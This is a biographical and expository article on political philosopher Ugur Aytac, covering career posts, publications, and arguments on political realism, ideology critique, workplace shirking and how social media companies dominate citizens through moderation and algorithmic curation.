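# Ugur Aytac: career and writings on political legitimacy and the power of technology companies

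## Education, posts and publications

Ugur Aytac (Uğur Aytaç in Turkish spelling) is a political philosopher at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. Aytac studies when power over other people is legitimate, looking at states, employers and, since 2021, the companies that run social media and search engines.

A few ordinary words have technical senses here. A power has *legitimacy* when its holders exercise it rightfully over the people subject to it. *Political realism* is the view that theorists should judge politics by standards drawn from politics itself and from social facts, without applying prior moral principles; realists call the opposite view moralism. A person is subject to *domination* when someone else has the capacity to interfere in their choices and they have no control over that capacity, even if the other person never interferes. The *public sphere* consists of the places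 and processes in which citizens form public opinion, many of them now online. *Digital Domination* (Aytac 2022) takes its account of domination from Philip Pettit, the Irish philosopher who did most to revive the republican theory of freedom, and its account of the public sphere from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

### From Istanbul to Utrecht

According to Aytac's CV of May 2026, they began an economics degree at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul in 2010, added philosophy a year later and finished both in 2015. They then took a master's in philosophy and economics at the University of Bayreuth in Germany, with a scholarship from the German Academic Exchange Service. In 2017 the exchange service offered them funding for a doctorate, but they declined it and went to the University of Amsterdam.

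Aytac's doctoral position in Amsterdam was a fully funded post in political theory, part of a project named "Legitimacy Beyond Consent". The Dutch Research Council funded the project through a Vidi grant, which it awards to researchers some years past their doctorate. Enzo Rossi and Paul Raekstad supervised the thesis. Rossi's University of Amsterdam profile lists a Vidi grant for 2016 to 2022.

Aytac soon published *Two Conceptions of Legitimacy* (2017), a reply to the philosopher Fabian Wendt, who had objected that realism cannot explain how a state acquires a moral right to rule. The article argues that realists were never trying to explain this, so the objection faults them for not answering a question they weren't asking. Aytac's CV and the Utrecht publication list both omit the article, which is why they begin in 2021.

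During the doctorate, Aytac also visited the philosophy department at York in 2019 and helped to start the Amsterdam Graduate Conference in Political Theory that year. In 2020 they convened a short course on experts, science and politics with Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist whose proposal for adversarial hearings Aytac later adapted to the control of algorithms. Amsterdam awarded the doctorate on 17 December 2021. The main claim of the 159-page thesis, *Alternatives to moralism: Political realist essays on power and legitimation*, is that political norms have several non-moral sources, each suited to a different task.

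Aytac stayed in Amsterdam from 2021 to 2022 as a lecturer and research fellow in the political science department. They then declined a postdoctoral grant from Portugal's science foundation, worth about €150,000, and took a postdoctoral post at Utrecht instead.

Given what Aytac has since published, it would be natural to assume that Utrecht made this appointment for work on the ethics of technology. It did not. The post belonged to "The Business Corporation as a Political Actor", as Aytac states on the project's website, and the European Research Council (ERC) paid for it. In CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, the project has the blunter name CORPORATOCRACY. Utrecht University's *The Business Corporation as a Political Actor* gives its dates as 2020 to 2025 and its leader as Rutger Claassen, a professor of political philosophy and economic ethics. The premise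 is that companies exercise political power, over their employees on the inside and over states and consumers on the outside, while theories of legitimacy in the social contract tradition deal only with individuals and the state. The team set out to ask whether such power can be legitimate at all, and it proposed three tests:

- whether companies respect the rule of law and fundamental rights;
- whether they decide democratically;
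- whether they meet the demands of social justice.

Aytac's own part of the project, as described by Utrecht University, begins with a theory of the firm from the standpoint of workers whom the firm dominates, with shirking as a possible means of resistance. It then turns to a "more applied" topic, whether the powers of the big technology companies in the public sphere set them apart from typical firms. Aytac had already written a first article on social media companies while in Amsterdam, before joining the project. The later articles reflect the project's interest in how companies are run, as much of what Aytac proposes for these companies concerns their boards, their duties and who takes part in their decisions.

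Aytac became an assistant professor in Utrecht University's Department of Philosophy and Religious Studies in 2023. Aytac's CV of May 2026 lists the post as tenured, but the CV of February 2024 does not, so tenure probably came between those dates. The 2026 CV also lists Aytac as managing director of the university's Ethics Institute from September 2026. In April 2026, the institute's *Staff* page listed Marcel Verweij as director and had no name beside "managing director".

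### Technology ethics, teaching and public work

Aytac's ties to technology ethics are fairly limited, and most are through Delft. In March 2023 they gave an invited talk at a workshop on the ethics and politics of technology at Delft University of Technology, and in 2025 they sat on the committee for Jonne Maas's doctoral dissertation there. For 2026 they joined the scientific committee of the 4TU-ESDiT conference, "Technology Ethics in Turbulent Times". 4TU is the federation of the four Dutch technical universities, and ESDiT is a Dutch research programme on the ethics of socially disruptive technologies. Aytac also taught a master's course, Democracy & Digitalization, at Amsterdam in autumn 2021 and to 15 students at Utrecht in autumn 2025.

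Aytac's CV lists political philosophy, democratic theory, power and legitimacy, resistance, and political realism as areas of specialisation. Philosophy of technology is listed at the next level down, among the areas of competence, with political economy and the philosophy of social science.

At Amsterdam, Aytac ran courses on political economy, on political theory and economic institutions, and on the ethics and politics of markets. At Utrecht, they lecture on political philosophy to about 75 undergraduates in the philosophy, politics and economics programme, and co-teach a course on institutions and the rise of capitalism. They also supervise a doctoral student and have been on the programme's board of examiners since 2023.

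Aytac gave a public lecture, "Should citizens govern Big Tech algorithms?", at the Utrecht Day of Philosophy in 2023. Earlier, they hosted five episodes of a Turkish-language podcast, "Political Philosophy Interviews", with the magazine Öncül Analytic Philosophy. Aytac dates the series to 2020 and 2021 on their CV, but a year later on their Utrecht profile.

### When the platforms came in

Aytac began working on social media companies in Amsterdam, before the ERC project. In September 2021, three months before Amsterdam awarded the doctorate, Aytac presented a paper on social media and democracy at the MANCEPT Workshops, a yearly meeting of political theorists in Manchester. The first run of Democracy & Digitalization began the same autumn. On 8 April 2022, the journal *Political Studies* accepted the finished article, *Digital Domination*. The article lists an Amsterdam address and credits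 the Vidi grant for "Legitimacy Beyond Consent", a project on the legitimacy of states and social orders.

Aytac's thesis was a work of political realism. *Digital Domination* takes up a new subject and draws on a different theory, Pettit's neo-republicanism, which holds that freedom is the absence of domination. Working within this theory, Aytac argues that social media companies dominate their users as citizens. Aytac also stayed interested in realism, and in 2022 helped organise a workshop at Utrecht on order, legitimacy and domination from "realist and republican perspectives". The people Aytac thanks in the article include Rossi and Raekstad, who supervised the thesis.

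The change of subject may also have been smaller than it looks. Part of *Alternatives to moralism* deals with informal power, particularly the power to keep certain views out of public debate. A company that decides which posts stay up and how many people see them has a good deal of this power.

Aytac worked on the next platform article, *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, both before and after the move to Utrecht. The article credits the Vidi and ERC grants, "in different phases", and proposes boards of randomly selected citizens to govern the platforms' algorithms. Aytac presented it in Manchester in 2022 and in Delft, Toulouse and Prague in 2023, and the *Journal of Politics* published it in October 2024. That same month, Aytac presented its successor, *What is the Point of Social Media?* (2025), at a workshop on the digital public sphere in Groningen. It argues that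 the law should give social media companies a democratic purpose in place of profit.

That last paper won a $10,000 prize. Sabancı University's *Award Topics* lists Aytac as one of three essay winners in the 2025 Sakıp Sabancı International Research Awards, whose theme was the realignment of values in a changing world order. The political theorist Wendy Brown won that year's special jury prize. The winning essay's subtitle, "Aligning Corporate Purpose with Democratic Values", differed slightly from the journal article's, but Utrecht University's *Uğur Aytaç received a Sabanci International Research Award* (2025) treats the two as the same paper.

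### The publications

Aytac's CV and the list at Utrecht University contain the same eight peer-reviewed articles, and the 2017 reply to Wendt brings the total to nine. Aytac wrote all of them alone except *Ideology Critique without Morality*, which was co-written with Rossi. The only article on the workplace, *In Defense of Shirking in Capitalist Firms* (Aytac 2023), came out of the shop-floor half of the ERC project. In it, Aytac treats avoiding work as resistance to managers whose power is illegitimate.

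| Article | Journal | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *Two Conceptions of Legitimacy* | *Kriterion* 31(3), 57–75 | September 2017; on the current publisher's site since September 2022 |
| *On the Limits of the Political* | *Constellations* 28(3), 417–431 | 2021 |
| *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* | *Social Theory and Practice* 48(1), 1–27 | 2022 |
| *Global Political Legitimacy and the Structural Power of Capital* | The *Journal of Social Philosophy* 54(4), 490–509 | 2023 |
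| *Ideology Critique without Morality* (with Rossi) | *American Political Science Review* 117(4), 1215–1227 | 2023 |
| *Digital Domination* | *Political Studies* 72(1), 6–25 | Online May 2022; issue 2024 |
| *In Defense of Shirking in Capitalist Firms* | *Political Theory* 52(4), 519–547 | Online 2023; issue August 2024 |
| *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* | *Journal of Politics* 86(4), pp. 1431–1445 | October 2024 |
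| *What is the Point of Social Media?* | *Philosophy & Technology* 38, article 26 | Online 20 February 2025; issue March 2025 |

The issue dates are a poor guide to the order in which Aytac worked. They place the turn to platforms in 2024, more than two years late. The article on global capital has a 2023 issue date, but Aytac presented a version of it in Amsterdam in June 2020, and the author's note in *Digital Domination* already lists the *Journal of Social Philosophy* among the journals that had published Aytac's work. A December 2020 talk in Budapest, "Ideology Critique without Moralism", also dates from the doctoral years, though the article with Rossi is dated 2023.

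Five of the nine articles are about realism, legitimacy and the criticism of social orders, three are about platforms, and one is about work. Aytac's Utrecht profile similarly puts theories of legitimacy first and social media companies second. Aytac writes there that theories of legitimacy should cover power structures such as patriarchy and capitalism.

Aytac's other publications are a policy piece and two book reviews. The policy piece, "Worker Agency in the Digital Age", is a short contribution to the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025*, written with Carina Prunkl, Joel Anderson, Jeroen Hopster and Juri Viehoff. The reviews cover Garett Jones's *10% Less Democracy*, in *Democratic Theory* (2021), and Onora O'Neill's *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication*, in *Metascience* (2023). In his subtitle, Jones recommends trusting elites a little more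 and the masses a little less, which is nearly the opposite of what Aytac later proposed for platforms.

Aytac's article on citizen boards deals with the algorithms that sort and recommend content on services such as Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Google. None of the titles is about AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) or catastrophic risk from AI.

In May 2026 journals had four more papers under review:

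- "Justifying A Labor Right to Counterpublics", on forums in which workers could form opinions of their own;
- "Realist Ideology Critique and Effective Worker Resistance", with Ozan Alakavuklar;
- "Legitimacy and Experimentation: What If There Are Alternatives?";
- "How To Do Political Theory in a Radical Realist Key", with Rossi, Raekstad and five others.

A fifth, "Political Experimentation Between Knowledge and Contestation", was still in progress. Judging by their titles, none of them is mainly about social media, and Aytac seems to be returning to the subjects of the workplace and the general theory of legitimacy. Aytac's profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, describes the current project as an experimental conception of legitimacy. Aytac wants to know how trying out institutions can help identify what a legitimate political order looks like.

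## Judging power without moral theory: legitimacy, ideology and resistance at work

A realist who gives up prior moral principles still needs some way to tell acceptable from unacceptable politics. Aytac looks for it mostly in standards of knowledge, asking whether people have good grounds for what they believe about the powers over them. The articles that develop this approach don't form a single system, and in places they are in tension with each other. But most of them express the suspicion that people often accept a power because that same power taught them to.

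### Which disputes belong in politics

Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, defends *agonism*, the view that democracy should make room for permanent conflict between opponents who recognise each other as legitimate, instead of aiming for rational agreement. Mouffe objects to "depoliticisation", which means putting an arrangement beyond dispute by calling the alternatives irrational, for example by claiming that biology settles the relations between men and women. The objection rests on a theory of meaning that Mouffe developed with Ernesto Laclau. According to this theory, people make sense of the world through systems of categories, every system excludes other possible ones, and power determines which are excluded. No standard of truth or rationality is therefore independent of politics, so nobody can appeal to one to keep a question out of politics.

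In *On the limits of the political*, Aytac accepts much of the complaint about depoliticisation but thinks that agonism lets in too much. The main test case is the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The dispute has the features Mouffe looks for in a political conflict: it bears on policy, parents' group identities shape it, and right-wing parties in Italy worked on a law to drop mandatory vaccination. Agonism therefore has to admit anti-vaccine campaigners as legitimate adversaries. Aytac calls this "overly permissive pluralism", the fault of a theory that provides no way to distinguish good politicisation from bad. It does practical harm because public debate has limited time and policy gets worse when false claims are given equal weight, as when the media treat industry-funded sources as being as credible as climate scientists.

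Mouffe does require opponents to share a "common symbolic space", which in liberal democracies means a commitment to liberty and equality for all. But most people who deny vaccine science don't object to liberty or equality. Requiring respect for science as well wouldn't exclude them either, because they generally say that they do respect science and that a few marginalised researchers are the real scientists. They are misapplying the word "science", but a theory with no standard of correct use gives no basis for saying so.

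Aytac finds such a standard in Ludwig Wittgenstein, on whom Mouffe also draws, and in the American philosopher Sally Haslanger. Haslanger separates a *manifest* concept, which is what speakers think they mean by a word, from an *operative* concept, which is how the word works in a community's practices. In most of social life, "scientific truth" refers to what comes out of institutions that practise peer review, replication and statistical rigour. Denialists use it for whatever they personally find convincing. They are therefore wrong by the standards of their own language community, and Aytac can show this without a universal theory of reason. The penalty is fairly mild. Denialists get less media coverage than scientists, and scientists go on talking to hesitant parents in local forums. The theoretical concession is larger, since Mouffe's followers would have to give up the claim that social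 reality is political at every level.

One worry is that the argument makes custom the standard for judging dissent. Aytac replies that radicals still have plenty of room, because words such as "justice" carry standards that speakers can use to criticise current practice. Aytac also concedes that if denialists lived in a wholly separate community, with their own working concept of science, nobody could show that they were making a linguistic mistake. Aytac thinks that denialists are not so isolated, citing evidence that they respond to effective public rebuttal. But this makes the argument weakest in the most divided societies, which probably need it most.

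### When acceptance of a state counts

*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) narrows a test of knowledge in the realist theory of the state. The test comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams.

Williams held that a state must offer each of its subjects an acceptable justification of its power, because a ruler who relies on terror has not solved the problem that politics exists to solve. The justification has to make sense within the subjects' own culture. It also has to pass what Williams called the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance doesn't count if it was produced by the coercive power being justified, for example through brainwashing.

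Aytac reads this as a test of knowledge, since it picks out a circular belief: the subjects trust their rulers only because the rulers taught them to. Williams, however, wanted the principle to detect domination, by which he meant actual coercion, open or hidden. (Pettit's concept of domination is broader and requires only the capacity to interfere.) Aytac argues that people can hold circular beliefs without being dominated in Williams's sense. A ruler might discriminate against one group, the outsiders, and so give everyone else a strong sense of shared identity with the ruler. These insiders then accept the ruler's claims purely out of loyalty to their own side. This is psychologically realistic, as experiments have found that even minimal groupings make people favour their own group. The insiders' acceptance comes from the exercise of power, so it fails Williams's test, yet the ruler hasn't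 coerced them. Aytac compares them to a citizen who learns that the police have arrested an attacker and starts going out late at night, perhaps too carelessly. The arrest influences the citizen's behaviour, although the police have coerced only the attacker.

Aytac therefore adds a second condition. Acceptance doesn't count if (i) the power in question is its sole cause and (ii) the ruler exercises that power, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is in question. Indoctrination through compulsory schooling still fails the test. So does censorship, because it leaves rulers with information that their subjects can't get. In-group loyalty passes, partly because the ruler may be as deluded as the followers.

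Aytac sets a fairly low bar for state legitimacy. Passion, bias and haste are permanent features of politics, so a stricter test would condemn states that dominate nobody. More demanding standards can be treated as part of other ideals, such as justice. An uncomfortable result is that a government that wins over a majority by persecuting a minority can count as legitimate for that majority. Aytac accepts this, calling such a system "partially legitimate" while granting that it subordinates the minority.

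### Power that produces its own justification

The loyal insiders receive little criticism there because the question is only about the state. In *Ideology Critique without Morality*, Aytac and Rossi (2023) ask what is wrong with the beliefs that support a whole social order. The insiders' belief would probably fail by their standard.

Aytac and Rossi start from the moral version of ideology critique, whose leading exponent is Haslanger. She holds that an ideology is bad when it organises people in unjust ways or distorts their understanding of what is valuable. The critic therefore needs moral knowledge, which she seeks partly among the people a practice harms and the movements they form. Aytac and Rossi answer that movements can be ideological too. An elite may capture an antiracist movement and draw its attention away from class or gender. Liberal and radical feminists each see themselves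 as the more emancipatory side, so a theorist who wants to follow feminism must first choose between them.

They also doubt that the moral premises add anything to the critique. If most people already think that exploitation is wrong, a critic of wage labour only needs to show them the facts that make it exploitative, and they can draw the conclusion themselves. Haslanger's approach relies on trusting people's judgement, and a critic who still tells them what morality requires doesn't seem to trust it.

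The alternative begins with a toy example, a patriarchal society in which most people believe that "father has everyone's best interests at heart". The trouble with this belief, for Aytac and Rossi, is that fathers taught it to everyone. A father vouching for fathers is like a scholar refereeing their own manuscript: the verdict might be right, but a sensible editor wouldn't rely on it. They call this *self-justifying power*, and the argument against it goes roughly as follows:

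1. One group, A, stands above another group, B, in a social hierarchy.
2. A produces a belief that makes the hierarchy seem legitimate. Nobody has to intend this.
3. A's power leads B to adopt the belief as well, and its spread helps to keep the hierarchy in place.
4. People tend to assess evidence in ways that suit their own group, a pattern that psychologists call politically motivated reasoning. A's belief in its own position is therefore likely to be a product of this bias.
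5. So the belief is unwarranted. People have a conclusive reason to reject it, and some reason to withdraw support from the practices it props up, at least until someone offers a better justification.

The bias alone isn't enough, because weak groups also reason in self-serving ways, but only the powerful can spread their version widely and shield it from challenge. An investigator therefore has to show that hierarchical power explains why the belief is so common, and that its persistence helps preserve the hierarchy. Both claims are empirical and probabilistic, so this approach uses social science for much of what Haslanger uses moral theory to do.

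The worked example is "neopatriarchy", a term for social orders in the Middle East and North Africa that merge a modernising state with the authority of fathers and elders. In Turkey, Meral Ugur-Cinar found that President Erdoğan's speeches present protesters as unruly women and youngsters, and the president as the father of the nation. Aytac and Rossi find circular justification at two levels. Governments preserve conservative family laws and keep feminist demands off the agenda, which helps patriarchal norms survive, and then appeal to those norms to justify their rule. Within the family, the older generation raises children to respect paternal authority, and this respect then legitimises the older generation and, by extension, the wider order.

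The evidence for this is uneven. Aytac and Rossi say they don't know whether state power alone keeps the norms alive, and one of the studies they cite on how families pass on patriarchal behaviour is about partner violence in Bangladesh, outside the region. One objection is that every society teaches its norms to its children. They reply that steep hierarchies probably exceed what a society needs to function, though they don't claim to know where that baseline lies. The example is better as a demonstration of the method than as proof about these societies. Aytac and Rossi mostly use it that way, and they picked a case that moral critics would probably judge the same way.

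Aytac and Rossi accept the objection that a belief's bad origin doesn't make the belief false, let alone make the social order bad. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming otherwise the genetic fallacy, and Aytac and Rossi limit their conclusion to avoid it. One person might support absolute monarchy because of childhood indoctrination, and another because Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* persuaded them. Exposing the indoctrination removes the first person's warrant but doesn't affect Hobbes's argument. Aytac and Rossi's critique likewise rules out one way of justifying an order. They don't judge the order overall or say what to do about it, and defenders of neopatriarchy can still look for an argument that isn't circular.

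This seems a good answer, but it leaves a gap in step 5. A failed justification gives people a reason to withdraw support only if the hierarchy needed a justification. Someone who thinks that existing institutions deserve compliance by default won't accept that it did. It is hard to see how to persuade them without a claim about how people ought to treat one another, which sounds a lot like morality.

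### Critics of the non-moral approach

In *Against realist ideology critique*, Sleat (2025) calls the proponents of this approach a small group. Magaña (2025), who cites Aytac and Rossi among them, calls the group a growing one. Sleat, also a political realist, first criticises the approach on its own terms and then argues that political theory shouldn't try to do without morality at all.

In *Ideology and suffering*, Ulrich (2025) is friendlier and finds ideas in Theodor Adorno that radical realists (the wing of realism that includes Aytac and Rossi) could use. But Ulrich thinks that radical realists struggle to explain which interests prompt and guide their criticism, and that they have difficulty with a particularly nasty feature of ideologies, the abuse of moral concepts to justify senseless suffering.

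Aytac and Rossi can answer the point about interests, because they distinguish what moves a scholar to investigate from what supports the conclusion. Hostility to patriarchy presumably motivated Carole Pateman's work on social contract theory, they write, but her argument rests on textual and historical evidence. The point about abuse is harder for them to answer. They can show that a moral belief serves the powerful, but to call it an *abuse* of a moral concept they would need an account of the concept's proper use. Aytac's earlier article on Mouffe may supply one, since it explains how people misapply concepts they share with everyone else.

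### The structural power of capital

Governments that win elections on promises to restructure finance often fail to deliver. One explanation is that investors could take their money elsewhere. They don't have to threaten to do so, because policy-makers can work out the cost. In *Global political legitimacy and the structural power of capital*, Aytac (2022) argues that theories of global legitimacy miss this kind of power. Some theorists assess only bodies that claim authority, such as the United Nations and the World Trade Organization. Others also assess multinational companies, such as those that push down wages in the garment and coffee trades, but count only power that someone exercises on purpose.

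*Structural power*, in the definition Aytac borrows, exists when institutions set the costs of one party's options so that it acts as another party prefers, whether or not the other party tries to bring this about. Aytac counts such power as political when it determines or restrains how political institutions work. Global investors have political power in this sense if the prospect of their leaving narrows what governments can do, but a firm that can only force another firm to lower its prices does not.

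Aytac identifies these investors with a "transnational capitalist class", a fairly close-knit business elite who sit on each other's boards and share norms and interests. One study of American congressional elections found that companies that shared directors were much more likely to fund the same candidates. This is evidence of a cohesive group more than of structural power, because capital flight would constrain governments even if the investors had never met. But Aytac needs a group, because Aytac treats political legitimacy as a relation between people, in which institutions may favour one side's preferences at the other's expense.

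Aytac describes all this as a problem of legitimacy rather than injustice because legitimacy depends on whether the actual people living under an institution would accept it on reflection, whereas a theory of justice can rest on the theorist's own judgement. The low bar for states still serves to distinguish tyrannies from other states, but once a state clears it, the question becomes whether the whole order around the state is legitimate. Aytac gives little practical advice beyond saying that a serious failure of legitimacy may give people some reason to engage in disruptive protest.

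### Shirking

Economists have long treated shirking as a problem for firms to solve. In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made the well-known argument that team members are tempted to slack off because their individual contributions are hard to measure, so a firm needs someone to monitor them. Many political theorists of the firm either agree or ignore the subject. Aytac thinks they look at the firm from its designer's standpoint, and asks instead what reasons a worker has.

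Aytac defines shirking as the everyday things that workers covertly do, or leave undone, to minimise their tasks or avoid managers' orders. The definition excludes theft and sabotage. It also excludes strikes, because they are open and take much more coordination.

On this view, shirking can be resistance because managers' power under present-day capitalism is illegitimate. Laws, norms and institutions leave workers as a group vulnerable to employers, even where a particular boss is kind. Aytac also draws on sociological evidence that shirking often responds to real grievances. It is more common where there is conflict, poor equipment or a lack of training, and workers tend to skip tasks they find meaningless. Shirking can also be unselfish. Daw Lay, a migrant garment worker in Thailand, described covering for absent colleagues by telling the supervisor they had gone to the toilet or to fetch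 thread. If the supervisor was going to come round again, Daw Lay pretended to repair her sewing machine.

Aytac finds three kinds of value in shirking. It has *diagnostic* value because lost output puts pressure on managers and owners to ask what is wrong with the workplace. It has *agency* value because workers get back some time and self-respect, though Aytac declines to call this freedom, since managers still have their power. It has *epistemic* value because workers who shirk together have to justify it to one another, which may weaken the influence of managers' talk about duty and company culture.

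These values give workers "pro tanto" reasons to shirk, meaning reasons that other reasons can outweigh. They are stronger where the work is hard to monitor, where many workers take part, and where open confrontation is too dangerous. Aytac presents shirking as a possible first step towards unions or strikes, not a substitute for them. He answers the objection that shirking would ruin firms by arguing that workers want to keep their jobs and can judge how much of it a firm can bear. Many stable firms already operate with shirking.

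Aytac doesn't defend shirking that leaves colleagues to pick up the slack. It damages trust and solidarity, so workers need a norm of reciprocity and a culture of answering to one another. Aytac admits that because shirking is covert, resistance is very hard to tell apart from selfish free-riding, and that nobody yet knows how much of each there is. The secrecy also weakens the diagnostic argument, because managers can't tell from a fall in output what caused it. Aytac acknowledges that they may respond with tighter discipline.

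A stranger problem with the epistemic argument is that workers may give up a belief under social pressure without having examined it. A worker who believes in hard work but has friends who shirk will feel some discomfort, and may resolve it by dropping the belief. Aytac adds that critical workers therefore have a reason to keep peer pressure strong, so that losing the friends would be worse than losing the belief. Aytac's defence is that managers' stories about work are a case of self-justifying power, so undermining them will generally leave workers with a less distorted view. That gives a reason to distrust the managers, but it doesn't show that the workers now have good grounds for what they believe.

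Aytac's co-written piece in the *Human Development Report 2025*, an edition devoted to AI, is also about workers' agency. The articles on ideology and shirking deal mostly with justifications that fail, and much less with which institutions would deserve acceptance. Aytac's current project on institutional experiments seems to start with that question. Experiments would suit a theory based on whether people would accept an institution on reflection, since people have more to reflect on after living under it for a while.

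## How social media companies gain power over citizens

In his work on ideology, Aytac asks why people accept the powers over them. Acceptance matters less with platforms. People can dislike how Facebook treats their posts but stay on it because everyone they want to reach is there. In *Digital Domination*, Aytac argues that this dependence makes citizens unfree, even when the companies behave well.

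### Pettit's framework

Domination, in Pettit's sense, is an uncontrolled capacity to interfere. Interfering means restricting a person's *choice menu*, the options open to them, by affecting the resources they need to use those options, including knowledge and access.

Pettit distinguishes private from public domination. Private domination happens between citizens, in families, workplaces and markets, and the state should reduce it as a matter of social justice. Public domination comes from the state, and citizens prevent it by controlling the state democratically. Elections don't give them enough control, because governments and majorities can ignore everyone else. Pettit therefore adds *contestatory democracy*, in which citizens can challenge official decisions effectively, for example through petitions, protests and public argument. People who repeatedly have to defend their proposals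 to opponents learn to offer reasons the opponents could accept. These exchanges produce shared norms, and proposals that violate the norms are no longer considered. Citizens can control a government this way without acting together, but they need a public sphere in which others will hear their challenges.

Aytac chose this theory because it models a whole democratic system, so it can show how the failure of one part affects the rest, and because it focuses on domination by identifiable agents. Radical republicans often find domination in structures that nobody directs, such as the labour market, and Aytac takes a similar view of investors in an article on global capital. But a company sets a platform's rules and can change them on purpose. Aytac also wanted to keep the model simple, which makes the theory less able to explain why rival companies, all selling advertising, might end up using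 their power in much the same way.

### A second master

Aytac classifies domination by its target, meaning the social role whose choices it threatens. Classifying it by the source of power would make all domination by companies private. A husband who controls his wife's housework and social life dominates her in her role within the family. If he can also curb her political rights, he dominates her as a citizen too. Aytac uses the term *quasi-public domination* for cases where a private actor dominates people in their role as citizens.

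Companies have long influenced politics by lobbying, and Aytac uses an analogy to explain why platforms are different. One outsider persuades a slave's master to treat the slave worse, while another gains the power to punish the slave directly. A lobbying company is like the first outsider, and a platform is like the second because it can act on citizens without going through the state. Aytac thinks the second case is worse, other things being equal, because the slave now has two masters to resist.

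The new label affects how urgent the problem is. Pettit treats public domination as the greater danger because a state outside democratic control can't reliably protect people from one another. If platforms weaken citizens' ability to challenge the state, they also put this protection at risk. The label also gives reason to doubt that the state stands above private powers and can simply control them, since some of them help shape how the state works. Aytac grants that husbands and employers can interfere with political rights too, but with platforms, a few companies hold this power over many people.

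### Deciding what citizens may post

The first mechanism is content moderation, the removal of posts and suspension of accounts. Companies ban hate speech, nudity and sexual violence, but people disagree about what counts as each, so moderators have a lot of discretion. Aytac cites complaints from Black activists that Facebook silenced their comments on racism, while other critics found the company too lenient on misogyny. In 2020, Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston non-profit, after it posted in support of Black Lives Matter.

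A suspended account, though a much milder penalty than a prison sentence, matters because political life has come to depend on these services. Movements use them to mobilise, politicians' visibility there affects their votes and donations, and public attention is concentrated on a handful of sites. Citizens are mostly just an audience for newspapers and television, and local forums reach few people without help from larger media. When one person leaves a platform, the public debate stays there. Aytac concludes that agreeing to a company's terms of service doesn't make its power acceptable, because people who refused would lose too much.

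On Aytac's account, a social media company can dominate its users even if it moderates well. Whether the moderators make morally right decisions is, Aytac writes, "beside the point". Suppose a tenant uses a platform to organise neighbours against a demolition plan. The platform removes threats, leaves political argument alone, explains its decisions and corrects its mistakes within a day, and no moderator ever touches the tenant's posts. For Aytac, the company still dominates the tenant because it could change its rules tomorrow, and the tenant would have no say in the change and nowhere comparable to take the campaign.

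The companies give users some voice. Users can flag posts, and Facebook has set up an Oversight Board that can overturn its decisions. But Pettit's theory requires citizens' means of influence to be unconditional, and these channels exist only as long as the companies' executives want them to.

### Changing the cost of an argument

The second mechanism is algorithmic curation, which leaves posts up but determines who sees them. Aytac begins with how citizens choose to argue. In *deliberative* mode they exchange reasons with opponents, and in *antagonistic* mode they fight for a position without seeking agreement. The same person can use both, and might reasonably refuse to debate with racists but want a careful discussion of euthanasia. These choices are part of political participation because they affect how public opinion forms, and through it what governments do.

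Curation interferes with these choices in stages:

1. A company earns more when people use its service more, so it ranks posts by the engagement it expects them to produce.
2. Appeals to group identity and negative emotion are good at producing engagement.
3. At a first moment, t1, a user clicks on such posts. The algorithm takes the clicks as a guide to what the user wants.
4. At a later moment, t2, the feed contains more of the same. Reaching other sources now takes more effort, and discussion with opponents is slower and more unpleasant because the surroundings are more hostile.

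The user can still deliberate at t2, but doing so is harder. Aytac uses t1 to answer a finding that people's own choices do more than algorithms to limit the opposing views they see. He argues that the choices users make at t1 feed the algorithm, which then changes the conditions under which they choose at t2.

Aytac argues that an algorithm that made it very hard to find like-minded people would also dominate users, even if it made debate more civil, because citizens sometimes need to band together against opponents. The argument is therefore fair to both deliberation and partisan conflict, but it is also very broad, since every way of ordering posts, including by date, makes some ways of arguing easier than others. Aytac measures the added difficulty against the situation before a given algorithm was introduced, and it isn't obvious why that earlier arrangement should count as neutral.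 This means the argument depends mainly on citizens having almost no control over the ranking.

### Objections

Social media gave a public voice to many people who had none, which may seem to contradict the claim that it narrows their choices. Aytac replies with Pettit's example of debtors and creditors. A loan widens the borrower's options, but if the creditor can then use the debt to push the borrower around, the creditor dominates the borrower within that wider range of options. Joining a platform can similarly benefit people while subjecting them to the power of the company that runs it.

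Others point out that democratic states already regulate platforms, from data protection to incitement, and that citizens control those states. Aytac answers that laws use vague terms such as "hate speech" and leave companies to apply them, much as labour law leaves managers to interpret many workplace rules. Where the law is precise and the fines are heavy, companies may remove too much content to avoid being fined. Legislation also changes more slowly than the technology. Regulation therefore leaves companies with discretion, though how much will vary by country.

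Press barons had enormous power over public debate long before Facebook, but Aytac sees two differences between their power and that of platforms. First, press barons' power came mainly from money, so public funding or pooled resources could create rival newspapers. A platform's power comes from network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it, and a rival can't just buy those users. Second, press owners control journalists, while platforms directly control what ordinary citizens say. Owning a newspaper gives someone unequal influence, as does having more free time for politics, but neither amounts to dominating other citizens. The contrast is less sharp in a small town with one newspaper, whose editor also chooses which citizens' letters to print.

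A final objection is that the harm to any one person may be trivial, since someone whose account is suspended can often open another. Aytac replies that small interferences add up. When Facebook removed photographs of breastfeeding as nudity, each removal was a minor annoyance, but thousands of them probably reinforced old norms about women's bodies. Likewise, one citizen who gives up on deliberation does little damage to democracy, but a large group might do a lot. This reply shifts the argument from what companies could do to the effects they actually have, which is an empirical question.

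### What the feed experiments found

In 2022 Aytac conceded that the evidence on echo chambers was mixed, and wrote that if only some users end up in them, only those users are subject to domination through curation. Experiments since then have mostly measured *affective polarization*, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the opposing one, or just their coldness towards opponents.

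The earlier large experiments, on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, tested chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts and fewer like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarization from any of them. Later researchers worked without the companies' cooperation, and most used browser extensions to alter what people saw.

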